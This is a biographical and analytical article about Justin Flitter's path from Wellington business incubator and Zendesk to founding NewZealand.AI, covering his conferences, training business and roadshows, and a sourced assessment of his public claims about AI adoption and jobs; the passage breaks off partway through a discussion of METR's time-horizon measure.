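# Justin Flitter: from digital marketing to founding NewZealand.AI

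## Work before AI: a business incubator, customer service and social media

Justin Flitter is a New Zealand marketer and event organiser who in 2017 founded NewZealand.AI, a business that teaches companies to use artificial intelligence. He came to the subject from small business, customer service and marketing rather than from research, and his career is an example of how someone with that background came to be hired to explain AI to companies. Most accounts of his earlier years come from Flitter himself or from agencies that sell his talks, so the few outside reports are important even though they are short.

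### The NRG Charitable Trust

In 2000 Flitter founded the NRG Charitable Trust in Wellington, where he had grown up. He was 20, according to NZTech's *Understanding the Future of AI*, a 2018 event notice. The trust was a business incubator, an organisation that gives new companies premises, advice and contacts. It helped "a dozen or so" new businesses get started, according to IdeaMensch's *Justin Flitter*, an undated interview apparently from 2010.

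After the trust's first year, Estelle Sarney reported in the NZ Herald that seven young companies had space on the sixth floor of Wellington Railway Station. The idea for the trust came from a meeting between Flitter and Roger Tweedy, a local employment specialist, who both wanted young working professionals to benefit from the experience of older ones. Wellington City Council provided a grant to start the trust, which then got much of its money from rent and some from sponsors. Each tenant's rent started low and rose in steps over 18 months, by which time the trust expected the business to move into its own premises.

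The trust took founders aged 18 to 30. Most worked in information technology, including a web designer, a software developer and a programmer. No two competed directly, so they could share contacts freely. Eamonn Kelly and Julie Allison, whose firm Capella Consulting was the first tenant, already had the New Zealand Police and Cathay Pacific as clients. Kelly told Sarney that the pair knew their product but were unsure whether they were running the company well. The trust gave them business advice and criticism, and they helped it with computers in return.

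Louise Parkin, who researched funding sources for charities, was too old for the scheme at 40. The trust put her on its board instead, and she later rented space as an anchor tenant, whose steady rent offset the younger firms' changing rents. She said a sales mentor she had met through another tenant turned her business around in three months. The trust also had about 200 contacts who used the network without renting a desk.

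Sarney's sources all had a stake in the incubator and spoke after only a year, and she gave no figures on how many firms survived. The incubator had seven tenants at that point, which fits Flitter's later total of about a dozen. His part in the daily running is harder to judge because the manager, Phil Sales, spoke for the trust, and the article mentions Flitter only as one of the two people behind the idea. It is also unclear how long the trust lasted.

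Flitter's later publicity usually calls the Wellington trust one of New Zealand's first business incubators. That may be right, but Sarney described it more narrowly, as filling a gap in an existing incubator market by concentrating on young founders. She also listed four general incubators for readers in the northern North Island, including The Icehouse and e-Centre Massey.

### Distribution, Student Job Search and Fishpond

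Flitter told IdeaMensch that after the incubator he ran a distribution business for four years, but he didn't name it or say what it distributed. He then spent 18 months at Student Job Search, a service that helps New Zealand students find work. In 2008 he moved to Auckland and worked for six months as customer service manager at Fishpond, an online retailer. Counting back from 2008, he ran the distribution business from about 2002 to 2006 and was at Student Job Search from roughly 2006 to 2008, though these dates are estimates based on his rounded figures.

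Two accounts from around the same time give Flitter different titles at Student Job Search. IdeaMensch lists him as Wellington regional manager. *Engaging online with Social Media* (2010), an IT Professionals New Zealand notice for a talk he gave that April, lists him as the former national contact centre team leader. He may have held both posts. If he did hold the contact centre job, his work in customer service began at Student Job Search rather than at Fishpond.

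When IdeaMensch asked Flitter about a mistake, he answered, "I tried to do everything in my business, I failed at it", and said he had learned to hire people with the skills he lacked. He did not say which business he meant.

### Zendesk

Flitter found his next job, at Zendesk, through a contact on LinkedIn, and was working there by about April 2009. Three people sharing one desk had launched the company in Copenhagen in 2007, and by 2009 it had a head office in San Francisco, ten staff and about 1,000 customers, according to the company history in *After the Shifts*, a conference paper by Kim and Nwanze (2021).

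Zendesk sold help desk software by subscription over the internet. Such software turns each customer question into a "ticket", a record that support staff can assign, discuss and close, so that the question doesn't get lost in somebody's inbox. In July 2010 Zendesk extended the system to Twitter (Zendesk, 2010). A company could now move a tweet into its support queue with one click, record the exchange on a ticket and consult colleagues privately while dealing with the person who had posted it.

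Flitter became Zendesk's Asia Pacific manager, covering India, the rest of Asia, Australia and New Zealand. IdeaMensch also introduced him as a "customer advocate" and business development manager. He looked for new customers and helped companies sort out their support problems. He also ran Zendesk's own Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn accounts, posting company news and answering users' questions. In a firm of that size, the regional title probably meant one person doing several jobs. None of the accounts of his time there mentions staff under him.

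Zendesk's Asia Pacific business grew, and by September 2011 Zendesk (2011) counted 1,200 customers in the region, including 700 in Australia and 200 in New Zealand, out of more than 10,000 worldwide. New Zealand Post was one of them. Flitter's contribution to this growth can't be separated out because the whole company was expanding very fast, with reported growth of 400 per cent in 2009–10.

Those figures came from the announcement of a new regional head office in Melbourne, with an initial team of five. Its managing director was Michael Folmer Hansen, a Zendesk vice president. Flitter's name does not appear in the announcement, and he may have left by then or stayed on in another role. His departure date cannot be established.

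### Social media consulting and advice

By April 2010, while working at Zendesk, Flitter was also writing a blog and running FlitterMedia, a social media consulting and mentoring business, with three partners. IT Professionals New Zealand called him a "serial tweeter" and said he had around 13,000 followers, presumably on Twitter.

The talk IT Professionals New Zealand advertised took place on 29 April 2010 at Microsoft's offices on the Auckland waterfront. The host was the organisation's new group for people in their twenties and thirties with up to ten years' experience in the industry. Entry cost five dollars, with beer and pizza provided. Flitter was to explain what social media was and how people and brands built communities on it, then go through the tools available at the time. He was also to cover how often to tweet, what not to say, how to answer a negative tweet and how to get others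 to pass a message on. The organisers asked the audience to bring their phones and tweet during the talk.

In the IdeaMensch interview, Flitter advised companies starting on social media to listen first, to learn what people were saying about them and on which sites. They should then find out who had the most influence on conversations about their brand and industry before taking part themselves. He warned that social media was "not about selling" but about relationships that benefit both sides.

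This is close to how a support desk works, since a company cannot answer a complaint it has not seen. Flitter's argument for the approach was commercial. He told IdeaMensch that opening up conversations with customers was the best marketing tool, because stronger relationships keep customers and raise earnings. He expected sales to follow from being useful. He used his own accounts to develop business and build a personal brand.

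He gave no figures to support the claim about earnings, and he had commercial reasons to believe it, since his employer sold software for handling these conversations and his consultancy sold advice on holding them. Others in his trade were saying similar things. Folmer Hansen argued at the Melbourne opening that social media had permanently changed customer service because customers now expected to reach a company directly through any channel they liked. Flitter had just returned from Connect Now, a conference in Sydney, where he had spent time with people he ranked among the best social media minds in the world. He described his job as passing on what he had learned there to more companies.

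In the interview, he also said he was watching location-based applications and their uses in marketing, as well as virtual currency, which he wondered how governments would tax. He was enthusiastic about how cheaply people could now try out an idea and fail. His method was to talk an idea over with friends and colleagues, secure the intellectual property and look for income as soon as possible. He thought ideas that needed a long fight usually failed anyway.

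### From 2011 to 2016

Flitter's career is least documented between Zendesk and 2017, and no employer, job title or company can be firmly assigned to him in those years. Nuvowork's undated profile, *Justin Flitter*, describes him as a chief marketing officer and founder of several businesses in fields including blockchain, social media and e-commerce, but does not name the businesses. NZTech's 2018 notice summarises the whole period from the incubator to NewZealand.AI as "many fails, a few wins" and a lesson in the power of communities.

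The only dated activity in this period is TEDxAuckland, a local conference of short talks held under licence from the American organisation TED. Celebrity Speakers' *Justin Flitter* describes him as a producer and emcee of the event since 2012. Saxton, another speaker agency, makes the same claim in almost identical sentences, so the two count as one statement, probably supplied by Flitter. ICMI's *Justin Flitter* says only that he has "helped produce" and emcee the event since that year.

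The more modest version of Flitter's role fits better with what the organisers have said. Elliott Blade, who holds the TEDxAuckland licence, told Jean Bell in *An Interview With Elliott Blade* that he joined the event in 2011 and began running it in 2012. In a 2015 article for the NZ Herald, a member of the group behind the event called Blade "our captain, producer". Flitter was therefore one of a team, and the agencies are the only source for his 2012 start date. Later descriptions gave him a larger role. The page for RNZ's 2024 public radio interview, *Bookmarks with Justin Flitter*, describes him as "the emcee and producer" of the event.

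### Marketing and mentoring roles

Flitter kept working as a marketer well after he founded NewZealand.AI. He was chief marketing officer of Virsae, a software-as-a-service company, when his appointment as a director of Business Mentors New Zealand was announced on 9 March 2022 (NBR, *Business Mentors NZ appoint new directors*, 2022). Business Mentors is a not-for-profit organisation that matches small businesses with experienced volunteers for a small fee. By its own count, it had helped around 80,000 businesses over thirty years (Scoop, *Business Mentors NZ Appoints Two New Directors*).

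Flitter joined the board with Kenina Court, an accountant. He spoke of his passion for "helping business leaders learn about and adopt new technology", and Business Mentors cited the Wellington incubator among his qualifications. Neither mentioned NewZealand.AI, which was then almost five years old. Either he or Business Mentors evidently thought his marketing career was the stronger credential in early 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released.

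The same announcement lists him as chair of the Tech Marketers Group, an association for people who market technology products. The group launched in April 2018 as the Technology Marketers Group, with Jane Smallfield and Bob Pinchin as co-chairs, according to ChannelLife New Zealand's *Kiwi tech marketers strengthen position by banding together* (2018). The co-chairs complained that New Zealand technology firms treated their sales and product teams as the heroes and left marketers out of senior management. More than 150 marketers were expected at the launch events in Christchurch, Wellington and Auckland. Flitter became chair at some point in the next four years. By its 2023 conference in Auckland, the group's programme included AI. The invitation, Tech Marketers' *The Future Of Tech Marketing* (2023), opened by saying that robots were coming for marketers' jobs.

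By July 2023 Flitter also had his own marketing agency, Unrivaled. He appeared on HealthTechX's *Becoming an UnRivaled healthcare or healthtech business* (2023), a podcast for the health technology industry, as Unrivaled's founder and a "fractional" chief marketing officer, a senior marketer whom companies hire part-time. The podcast is the earliest dated record of the agency. He was still at Virsae in March 2022, so he may have started Unrivaled between then and July 2023, but no founding date is available.

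He appears to still hold most of these positions. In May 2026, Essential Talent's *Justin Flitter* listed him as a director of Business Mentors, chair of the Tech Marketers Group, and producer and emcee of TEDxAuckland. ICMI's page for 2026 lists the same three roles. However, speaker agencies are slow to remove old titles, and confirmation from the organisations is older. The Tech Marketers Group last named him as its chair, and as a Business Mentors director, in the September podcast episode Tech Marketers Group's *Justin Flitter* (2024). His role at Unrivaled is the least certain, because Essential Talent calls him its founder, which would be true even if the agency no longer took clients.

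## Founding NewZealand.AI and building it into a training and events business

### From voice assistants to NewZealand.AI

Flitter became interested in AI in 2015 through the voice assistants Amazon Alexa and Google Home, according to *Better business productivity*, a June 2024 interview with him in NZBusiness. He was curious about how they were changing communication and customers' experience of companies. He had already run support queues and Twitter accounts, and voice assistants were another way customers might reach a business.

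Scoop's *In tech, the curious have the advantage*, a November 2017 promotional release for one of his events, instead dates his curiosity about AI to February of that year and ties it to his work as a marketer. The release is better evidence than the interview because it came nine months after the fact, while the interview came nine years after. Google did not announce Google Home until May 2016, so that part of the 2015 story cannot be right. He may well have noticed Alexa in 2015 and taken up AI more seriously in early 2017. There is no trace of any AI work by him before 2017.

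By mid-2017 he had seen an unmet need among non-technical business people. They had very little support with AI, he argued in eCommerceNews New Zealand's *AI New Zealand platform launch helps businesses get in on the action* (2017), while software developers working on it already had an active community. Business leaders knew that AI would affect their planning, marketing and the skills they needed. They wanted to know what types of AI existed, where their company could use them, and whom to hire or work with. He thought they should start by training their own people and creating a data strategy, a plan for what information the company collects and how it will use it.

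NewZealand.AI launched in July 2017 to inform, support and showcase New Zealand businesses that used AI. It began as a website and a series of meetings. Flitter planned to fill the site with learning resources and tools with partners' help, and by November he had published several podcast interviews with people in the local AI industry.

NewZealand.AI launched in July 2017. eCommerceNews New Zealand reported on 8 August 2017 that the launch had taken place the month before, and the Scoop release also gives July. NZTech's 2018 notice gives Flitter's age as 20 for the incubator and 37 for NewZealand.AI, which fits 2017, give or take a year. RNZ's 2024 programme page gives 2016, which looks like a mistake.

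The meetings, called AIHappyHour, took place monthly in Auckland. eCommerceNews New Zealand reported that each drew 100 to 150 people, but the business was only a few weeks old at the time, so the figure can rest on very few meetings. By November there had been five, and Flitter said all of them had sold out. At the sixth, on 16 November, five local companies gave short talks, and then the panel and the audience held a discussion. The speakers included Danu Abeysuriya, founder of the software company Rush Digital, and Danny Tomsett of FaceMe, which made animated characters called "digital employees" that talk to customers. Flitter left the technical questions at these meetings to the developers and data scientists who came.

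### AI-DAY

Within weeks of the launch, Flitter announced two conferences at the ASB Waterfront Theatre in Auckland: AI-DAY for business leaders on 28 March 2018 and AI-DAY for Marketers on 5 July. The first went ahead, but there is no record that the second did, and he may have dropped it.

NewZealand.AI presented AI-DAY jointly with AI Forum New Zealand, an industry association. IT Brief New Zealand's preview, *AI experts discuss what to do when a robot takes your job* (2018), named Flitter as the founder and reported that more than 600 people were expected. The event drew 500, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Microsoft's VP of AI business opens AI-DAY 2018* (2018). That was more than three times the attendance at the largest AIHappyHour.

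Jarocinski (2018) described the conference in *AI-Day*, written for Theta, the technology consultancy where he worked. Clare Curran, the minister responsible for the government's digital services, opened the conference with a speech on the government's role in AI. Steven Guggenheimer of Microsoft showed PowerPoint translating a speaker's words on the slide as he talked. Mark Sagar of Soul Machines demonstrated Baby X, an animated infant that appeared upset when he hid from it. One panel concluded that New Zealand boards had only a high-level awareness of AI, that many companies did not know where to start, and that the lack of a data strategy was holding them back. Flitter had described the same needs eight months earlier, but a panel at his own conference is weak evidence that he was right.

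Auckland Theatre Company's ticket page listed eight supporters for the event: Microsoft, Westpac, Auckland University of Technology (AUT), Qrious, Jade Software, Soul Machines, Pure Storage and IBM. Five of them also supplied keynote speakers, and Amazon was the only other organisation in the advertised keynote line-up. Supporters commonly speak at trade conferences, but this meant that people who came to learn whether they needed AI heard much of the case from companies that sold it.

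AI-DAY returned on 27 and 28 March 2019 under the theme "AI is Everywhere". It opened in the afternoon with a pōwhiri, a Māori welcome ceremony, and continued the next day with sessions on privacy, education, health and real estate, according to Scoop's *AI Day 2019 starts today* (2019). Sean Gourley, a New Zealander who had founded the American machine intelligence company Primer, was among the headline speakers, and his topic was fake news and the manipulation of algorithms. NZBusiness' *AI-DAY*, an advance notice, advertised more than 650 attendees, but no actual attendance count is available.

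The second year also had a weekend "hackfest", which Microsoft and the AI company Aware Group presented, and eight 90-minute workshops at AUT. AUT told business people that they did not have to be data scientists or developers to attend, which was true of some sessions. The consultancy Data Insight taught people how to find a business problem that AI could solve, and Aware Group took beginners through four AI techniques on their own laptops. But Microsoft's session covered how to deploy and monitor a machine learning model on Azure, its cloud computing service, which would have been difficult for the managers Flitter had set out to help.

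The conferences took place in 2018 and 2019, although later profiles of Flitter disagree about the dates. Celebrity Speakers and Essential Talent both give 2017 and 2018, a year too early. eCommerceNews New Zealand called the March 2018 conference the first, and AUT's pages announced the 2019 event as a return and said that AUT would "again" have a presence. AUT sponsored the conference, but it had no reason to misdate workshops held in its own rooms.

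Celebrity Speakers also calls the two events the largest AI conferences in New Zealand. Five hundred people was a big audience for an AI conference in a small country in 2018, but none of the profiles containing this claim compares AI-DAY with any other conference.

### After ChatGPT: the EMA classes and The AI Show

There is no sign of an AI-DAY after 2019. New Zealand went into its first Covid-19 lockdown in the last week of March 2020, which would have prevented a third AI-DAY at the usual time of year. NewZealand.AI is hard to trace over the next three years, when Flitter was earning at least part of his living as a marketing executive.

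The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "changed everything", according to the programme notes for Brave New Coin's *Scaling Business with AI Superpowers* (2023), a podcast on which Flitter was a guest. In 2017 a company that wanted AI usually had to build it or pay someone else to, which is why AI-DAY had focused on data and hiring. Employees could open ChatGPT in a browser, so the non-technical people Flitter had been addressing since 2017 could now use AI themselves, and he could teach them how in an hour.

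By August 2023 he was teaching for the Employers and Manufacturers Association (EMA). EMA's *How AI Is Shaping Our Future* advertised a one-hour webinar on 23 August about what AI is, its business uses and the myths around it. The next class, on 20 September, was a beginner's guide to ChatGPT. According to EMA's *ChatGPT & Me*, it covered how ChatGPT works, its shortcomings and risks, how to word prompts to change its answers, and plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other services.

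EMA offered companies two private workshops with Flitter. EMA's *Artificial Intelligence for business* describes a one-hour AI Accelerator, held in person or online, and a three-hour Enable AI Executive Workshop. The Accelerator was for a whole workplace. It introduced generative AI, gave examples relevant to the company's industry and suggested how employees might use the tools in their jobs.

The executive workshop was for senior managers and board members, and focused more on decisions. Participants learned what AI could and could not do and what good governance required, with legal advice from EMA's own lawyers. They then worked out the business case by identifying possible uses and the results each should produce, and ranked those uses by priority to make a "roadmap" for adoption. Afterwards the company received a summary report with recommendations and next steps. The workshop was closer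 to consulting than to the talks Flitter was giving elsewhere. It is unknown how many companies bought it.

The monthly meeting, AIHappyHour, had meanwhile presumably been renamed The AI Show, since Celebrity Speakers dates the show to the founding of NewZealand.AI. EMA's 2023 profile of Flitter put its audience at 200 to 300, twice the 2017 figure. Both numbers probably come from Flitter.

One edition, which EMA's *The AI Show* billed as the last in its AI series, was an evening of company stories and a panel titled "Adapt or die". Several of the speakers had appeared at Flitter's events years earlier. Abeysuriya had spoken at the November 2017 meeting, and Greg Cross of Soul Machines had spoken at the first AI-DAY. Lena Waizenegger had been a panellist at the second AI-DAY while an academic at AUT, and by then worked on automation at Air New Zealand. EMA's head of legal and a security consultant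 joined them to answer questions about compliance and security.

### The AI Ambassador Course and speaking

Flitter joined the online course platform Circle in July 2025, according to his profile there, and sells the AI Ambassador Course through it. An "ambassador" is someone who influences how an organisation uses AI, whether or not they work in technology. Circle's *AI Ambassador Course* describes a practical two-hour workshop for business leaders, managers and directors. The 2025 version has 24 lessons in seven sections.

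The course starts with what AI can do now. It then covers how to choose tasks that promise a high return and an early success, how to manage data privacy, intellectual property and other risks, and the range of products from simple assistants to company-wide systems. By the end, students should be able to draw up an AI roadmap for their organisation and write rules for using AI. The executive workshop has much the same outcome, but one person can buy the course without the rest of the management team. The course listing doesn't give a price or the number of students.

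Talks are the best-documented part of the business. ICMI credits Flitter with more than 100 presentations on AI in the past three years, and Celebrity Speakers credits him with hundreds since 2017, as well as dozens of executive workshops. Neither agency says how it counted, but his engagements are easy to find. Property Council New Zealand's *AI in Retail* announced that he would give the opening keynote at RECON 2025, a conference for owners and managers of retail property, on how AI was changing shops and the space they need. The Property Council later praised the session in a testimonial as accessible and practical.

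Flitter's keynotes last 30 to 40 minutes, and Essential Talent offers workshops, executive briefings and AI Ambassador training as follow-ups. Local business groups bring him in for longer sessions. The South Canterbury Chamber of Commerce arranged a master class in Timaru on 4 March, apparently in 2026, where participants were to identify tasks they could hand to AI. They could then take further training on ChatGPT and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Workshop to teach AI tool use*.

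### The roadshows of 2024 and 2026

NewZealand.AI did almost all its in-person work in Auckland until 2024, when the Great New Zealand AI Roadshow took its classes to the rest of the country. The roadshow had ten events that year, according to ICMI, and NZTech's *The Great New Zealand AI Roadshow* gives the dates as 22 August to 12 September. NewZealand.AI itself hosted the Auckland event in a lounge at Mt Smart stadium. AI Forum New Zealand's *The Great New Zealand AI Roadshow* advertised the events to non-technical people in any industry, offering a look at current tools, examples from New Zealand businesses and an explanation of the legal risks.

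The stop in Invercargill, at the southern end of the South Island, is the only one with an independent report. Flitter encouraged people to look for uses for AI in their own processes and workflows, and spoke about jobs and security, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI specialist presents roadshow for businesses*. Clare Hamill, who works for the employment service Connected NZ, told the newspaper she was amazed at how fast the technology was changing. She thought AI could produce training videos for immigrants starting work on Southland's dairy farms. She had no technical role and left with a specific use in mind, which was the purpose of the day. But hers is a single reaction from around the time of the event, and it does not show whether anyone made the videos.

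The roadshow returned in 2026 with the bank ANZ as its partner. ANZ's *Industry insights and sectors* lists eight events in May and June 2026. The first was in Auckland on 15 May. HRD's *New Zealand expands AI Advisory Pilot after 'strong demand'* lists the later stops as Nelson, Napier, New Plymouth, Tauranga, Hamilton, Wellington and Christchurch, but has the tour running into July, so one of the later dates may have moved.

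Each event was a full-day master class for business owners, senior leaders, human resources managers and other professionals who wanted to "work smarter", as ANZ's *The Great New Zealand AI Roadshow* put it. Speakers covered six subjects:

- leadership and readiness for change
- the data and computer systems a company needs before it can use AI well
- privacy, legal compliance and responsible use
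- workflows in which people and AI share the steps
- staff skills and planning for the skills a company will need
- how to measure whether AI has paid for itself

New Zealand businesses described their decisions about AI and the difficulties they had faced, and presenters demonstrated tools live. In a practical use-case workshop, participants went through the work of their own business to find where AI would make the most difference. In his NZBusiness interview, Flitter had suggested doing this by looking for tasks that are "dull, dangerous, dirty, or dear" and trying a general tool such as ChatGPT on them first. An office manager might pick the weekly job of summarising long reports because it is dull and takes up paid hours.

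Everyone who attended received a personalised action plan and free ongoing access to the AI New Zealand Academy, NewZealand.AI's own training programme. ANZ did not explain how the organisers personalised the plans. It stated in a disclaimer that the day was for information only and was no substitute for professional advice.

Cameron Brewer, the Minister for Small Business and Manufacturing, used the Auckland opening to announce an expansion of the AI Advisory Pilot, which pays up to half the cost of expert help with AI, to a limit of $15,000. The pilot grew from 50 places to 150, according to *More practical AI support for small businesses* (2026), a notice from the business ministry, MBIE. Brewer praised the "strong turnout" at the opening but gave no figure.

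Business Mentors New Zealand, of which Flitter is a director, launched two AI tools for its mentors at the same event. One records and organises the outcomes of mentoring sessions, and the other gives mentors anonymised business information to help them prepare. The launch brought together his board role and his own business, two activities that had seemed quite separate in 2022.

### How the business earns money

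NewZealand.AI has earned money from tickets, sponsors, workshops, courses and speaking. Its accounts are not available, so the share from each is unknown, but enough prices are available to compare what it and its partners charged. All prices are in New Zealand dollars.

| Product | Date | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIHappyHour showcase evening | 2017 | $35 | Scoop |
| AI-DAY ticket | 2018 | $495 or $595, depending on the seat | Auckland Theatre Company |
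| AI-DAY ticket | 2019 | $595, or $495 early | AUT |
| Pass to all eight AI-DAY workshops | 2019 | $295 | AUT |
| One-hour EMA webinar | 2023 | $45 plus tax, free to EMA members | EMA |
| The AI Show at EMA | about 2023 | about $250, judging from a 20 per cent discount worth $50 | EMA |
| Executive workshop through EMA | about 2023 | $5,000 to $10,000, depending on company size | EMA |

A full AIHappyHour of 150 people at $35 each would have brought in $5,250. That is about the price of the cheapest executive workshop, which took three hours and needed no line-up of speakers, though EMA presumably kept part of the workshop fee. Even so, the AIHappyHours probably helped the business more by introducing Flitter to companies that might later hire him than through ticket sales.

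AI-DAY was a bigger venture. If 500 people had paid full price in 2018, ticket revenue would have been about $250,000 to $300,000. It was probably lower, since speakers and sponsors' staff seldom pay for conference tickets, and it also had to cover the theatre and travel. Sponsorship would have helped, but none of the sponsors has published what it paid. ANZ's contribution to the 2026 roadshow, for which NewZealand.AI sold the tickets through its own website, is also unpublished, as are Flitter's speaking fees.

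There is little evidence of new activity since the roadshow ended. The most recent sign of the business's standing is a study by Ez-AI, a competing Auckland consultancy, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 13 November in *AI assistants give patchy recommendations to NZ firms*. Ez-AI put 22 questions a buyer might ask to several AI assistants and collected 176 answers. AI New Zealand, as Flitter's business is also known, appeared in 36 answers, the same number as the accounting firm PwC. Deloitte appeared in 41 and the technology company Datacom in 39.

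That is a remarkable position for a business built around one person, but it reflects NewZealand.AI's online visibility and is little evidence of its sales or the quality of its teaching. The assistants relied heavily on a few web articles ranking the country's best AI consultants, and Ez-AI's founder, Skene Bennellick, warned that several were published by consultancies that had ranked themselves first. When Ez-AI turned off web search, the GPT and Claude models it tested mostly named larger firms.

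## What he tells the public about AI, and how it has held up

### The case for using AI

Flitter's main message is that AI should take over tedious, repetitive tasks so people can spend more time on relationships, creativity and work that needs emotional intelligence. He told the Otago Daily Times in Invercargill in 2024 that AI was changing how people worked rather than what they did, and that businesses using it were seeing massive productivity gains.

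The argument is strongest when applied to competition between firms. An employee who spends less time summarising reports can spend more of it with customers, so the company cuts the cost of routine work and may also improve its service. If a rival does this first, a company that changes nothing falls behind. Flitter told a conference in Fiji, apparently in 2023, that "denying that AI will impact you or your business is a huge risk", according to *AI for Business leader says AI-denial poses the biggest risk*, an account of his talk by the architecture firm Pacific Environments. He thought companies that encouraged curiosity about AI while managing its risks would have an advantage.

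This depends on the gains being real, and the local evidence is mostly companies' own assessments. In September, *New Zealand firms split on AI as strategy gap widens* (Sugue, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,000 New Zealand businesses by Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and AI services. Of the businesses using AI, 69 per cent said it had made them more productive and 84 per cent said it had increased revenue. But only 34 per cent were confident that they could measure the return on their spending, so many of the reported gains were probably guesses.

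Flitter's practical advice is cautious by comparison. He suggests trying a general tool on "dull, dangerous, dirty, or dear" tasks first. He recommended that companies using ChatGPT have a business account, training, support and rules for protecting data. In June 2024 he told NZBusiness that small firms mainly used AI as chatbots for customers or staff training, as assistants for research and email, and as digital avatars that made marketing videos cheaper.

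In the same interview he rejected the objection that a company might not have enough data. This was a change from 2017, when he told companies to begin with a data strategy. The change makes sense, because a company can use ChatGPT without collecting data to train its own model.

He also called it a misconception that AI was too expensive or complex. A survey commissioned by Prospa, a small-business lender, later supported him somewhat on cost. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand small businesses adopt AI as hold-outs shrink*, reported that only 12 per cent of the firms not using AI cited upfront expense as a barrier. The most common barrier was uncertainty about the return, at 34 per cent, and 32 per cent did not know which tools suited them. Choosing a specific task before a tool is a reasonable answer to both problems.

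Flitter sells the training he recommends through his courses, workshops and roadshow, so he gains when companies decide they need help. His advice may still be right, since the Prospa results suggest that many small firms do lack guidance. His commercial interest is easier to see in what he leaves out. When NZBusiness asked whether AI had any downsides for small firms, he said the benefits outweighed them. The only difficulty he described was that AI might expose weaknesses in a company's practices, which guidance and support could fix.

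### The risks he names

In Invercargill, he was more specific about risks. He said free AI writing tools drew on public material from the internet without crediting sources, so people who used them risked plagiarism. He also called shadow AI, the tools that staff use without their employer's oversight, "a big security risk".

Shadow AI is a particular problem for someone with his message, since employees who hear that they must use AI may not wait for their employer to choose a tool. An employee could paste a client's contract into a personal chatbot account, and the employer would have no control over where the text went. Flitter's remedy is to provide approved tools and teach people to use them. He considers the risks real but manageable, which is why he could warn about security in Invercargill and still tell NZBusiness that "too many privacy and security risks" was a misconception.

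Flitter told NZBusiness that 48 per cent of New Zealand organisations used AI, but only 53 per cent had a policy on its use and 24 per cent had legal guidelines. He did not name his source or say whether the last two figures covered all organisations or only those using AI.

Flitter acknowledged in Fiji that AI is "not right all the time" and lacks the context that makes a message relevant to its reader. But his explanation to the Otago Daily Times that AI could now "self-learn" from billions of daily interactions was misleading. A chatbot does not normally retrain itself as people talk to it, though its developer may use some conversations to train a later version, depending on the product and the user's settings. Business accounts usually exclude customers' data from training, which is a good reason to follow his advice to get one.

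### From "a misconception" to layoffs

In Invercargill, Flitter called job losses from AI a misconception because he expected companies to redistribute roles. "For the most part, it's not going to take your job", he said. He expected AI to take over some tasks and help people with the rest. He also said that employers were paying people with AI skills up to 30 per cent more, and that people reluctant to use AI could quickly become irrelevant.

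That last warning already implied that some people would lose out. So did a line he had used in Fiji, that AI is less likely to take your job than someone who is better at using it. Celebrity Speakers still uses that line to advertise his talk on the future of work. It is meant to encourage people to learn, and it is sensible advice for individuals. But it describes one worker replacing another, which leaves the total number of jobs unchanged.

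By June 2025 he had gone further. While discussing AI in business and taking listeners' questions on Kerre Woodham's Newstalk ZB programme, he said that New Zealand firms were already letting people go because of AI. He had given a more comfortable picture in Invercargill, though this was not a complete reversal, since "for the most part" had left room for exceptions. His remark is weak evidence of how many jobs have been lost to AI, because an employer that blames AI for layoffs may have had other reasons to cut staff.

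A caller to the programme told Flitter that law firms would need three lawyers instead of thirty. That follows if one lawyer using AI can do the work of ten and the amount of legal work stays the same. Flitter's statement about layoffs concedes the caller's point that AI can reduce the number of people a firm employs. Learning to use AI affects which lawyers keep their jobs, but the firm would still need only three even if all thirty were equally good with it.

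One better reply to the caller is that cheaper legal work could attract clients who now go without a lawyer, so firms could need more than three lawyers. Firms could also move people into other work, which is the redistribution Flitter predicted in 2024, but he gave the Otago Daily Times no figures showing that this was happening. The ratio of ten to one is also doubtful, because lawyers spend part of their time judging what a client should do, and current models are weaker at that than at tasks with a checkable answer. The caller was probably right that firms would need fewer lawyers, but may well have exaggerated the drop. Even a cut from thirty lawyers to twenty would leave ten people looking for work.

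### The 18-month forecast

Flitter told NZBusiness in June 2024 that the next 18 months would bring rapid adoption and make AI "a fundamental aspect of business operations". That period ended in December 2025, and the closest available check is Prospa's March 2026 survey, which found that 50 per cent of small firms used AI in some form and 45 per cent did not use it.

Use then rose quickly. In the next survey, which Mitchell reported in October 2026, 59 per cent of 501 small firms used AI and 36 per cent did not. The firms all had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Their answers also separated those trying AI from those that had made it part of their work:

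| How small firms used AI, October 2026 | Share of all firms |
|---|---|
| Integrated across several functions and strategically important | 7% |
| Used in specific functions | 33% |
| Experimenting | 19% |
| Not using AI | 36% |

Only the 7 per cent clearly fit Flitter's description. Firms using AI in specific functions could also count, since a builder who relies on it for every quote might reasonably call it fundamental. Including them brings the total to 40 per cent, still a minority ten months after his deadline.

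The AWS study included larger companies and found a similar pattern. Half of the businesses used AI consistently, but only 15 per cent had a formal AI strategy. Of those using AI, 19 per cent had reached what AWS called advanced adoption. If "those using AI" means the half that used it consistently, about one business in ten had reached that stage.

Both sponsors have something to gain from these surveys. AWS sells AI services and would benefit if adoption looked normal, which makes its low figure for advanced use more believable. But it also offers training, so it would also benefit from a gap between using AI and having a strategy. Prospa's interest is less direct, but it lends to the kind of firm it surveyed. The two surveys agree, which makes them more convincing together than either would be alone.

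Flitter was therefore right that adoption would spread but wrong about how soon most firms would depend on it. His figure of 48 per cent for 2024 covered organisations of unspecified size, while Prospa's 50 per cent for March 2026 covered only small ones, so the two figures do not show that adoption barely changed.

Some of his other predictions are too loose to test. He said in Fiji that AI would generate more than 30 per cent of marketing content "in the next few years" and that feature-length films made with AI would arrive very soon. In Invercargill he promised 100 years of innovation in the next ten, without saying how to measure it.

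### Doubling every seven months

In June 2025 Flitter also said that AI's abilities were doubling every seven months and that AI would be able to do month-long tasks by 2030. The seven-month figure matches a trend measured by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but METR's measure covers a much narrower range of work than "AI's abilities" suggests.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

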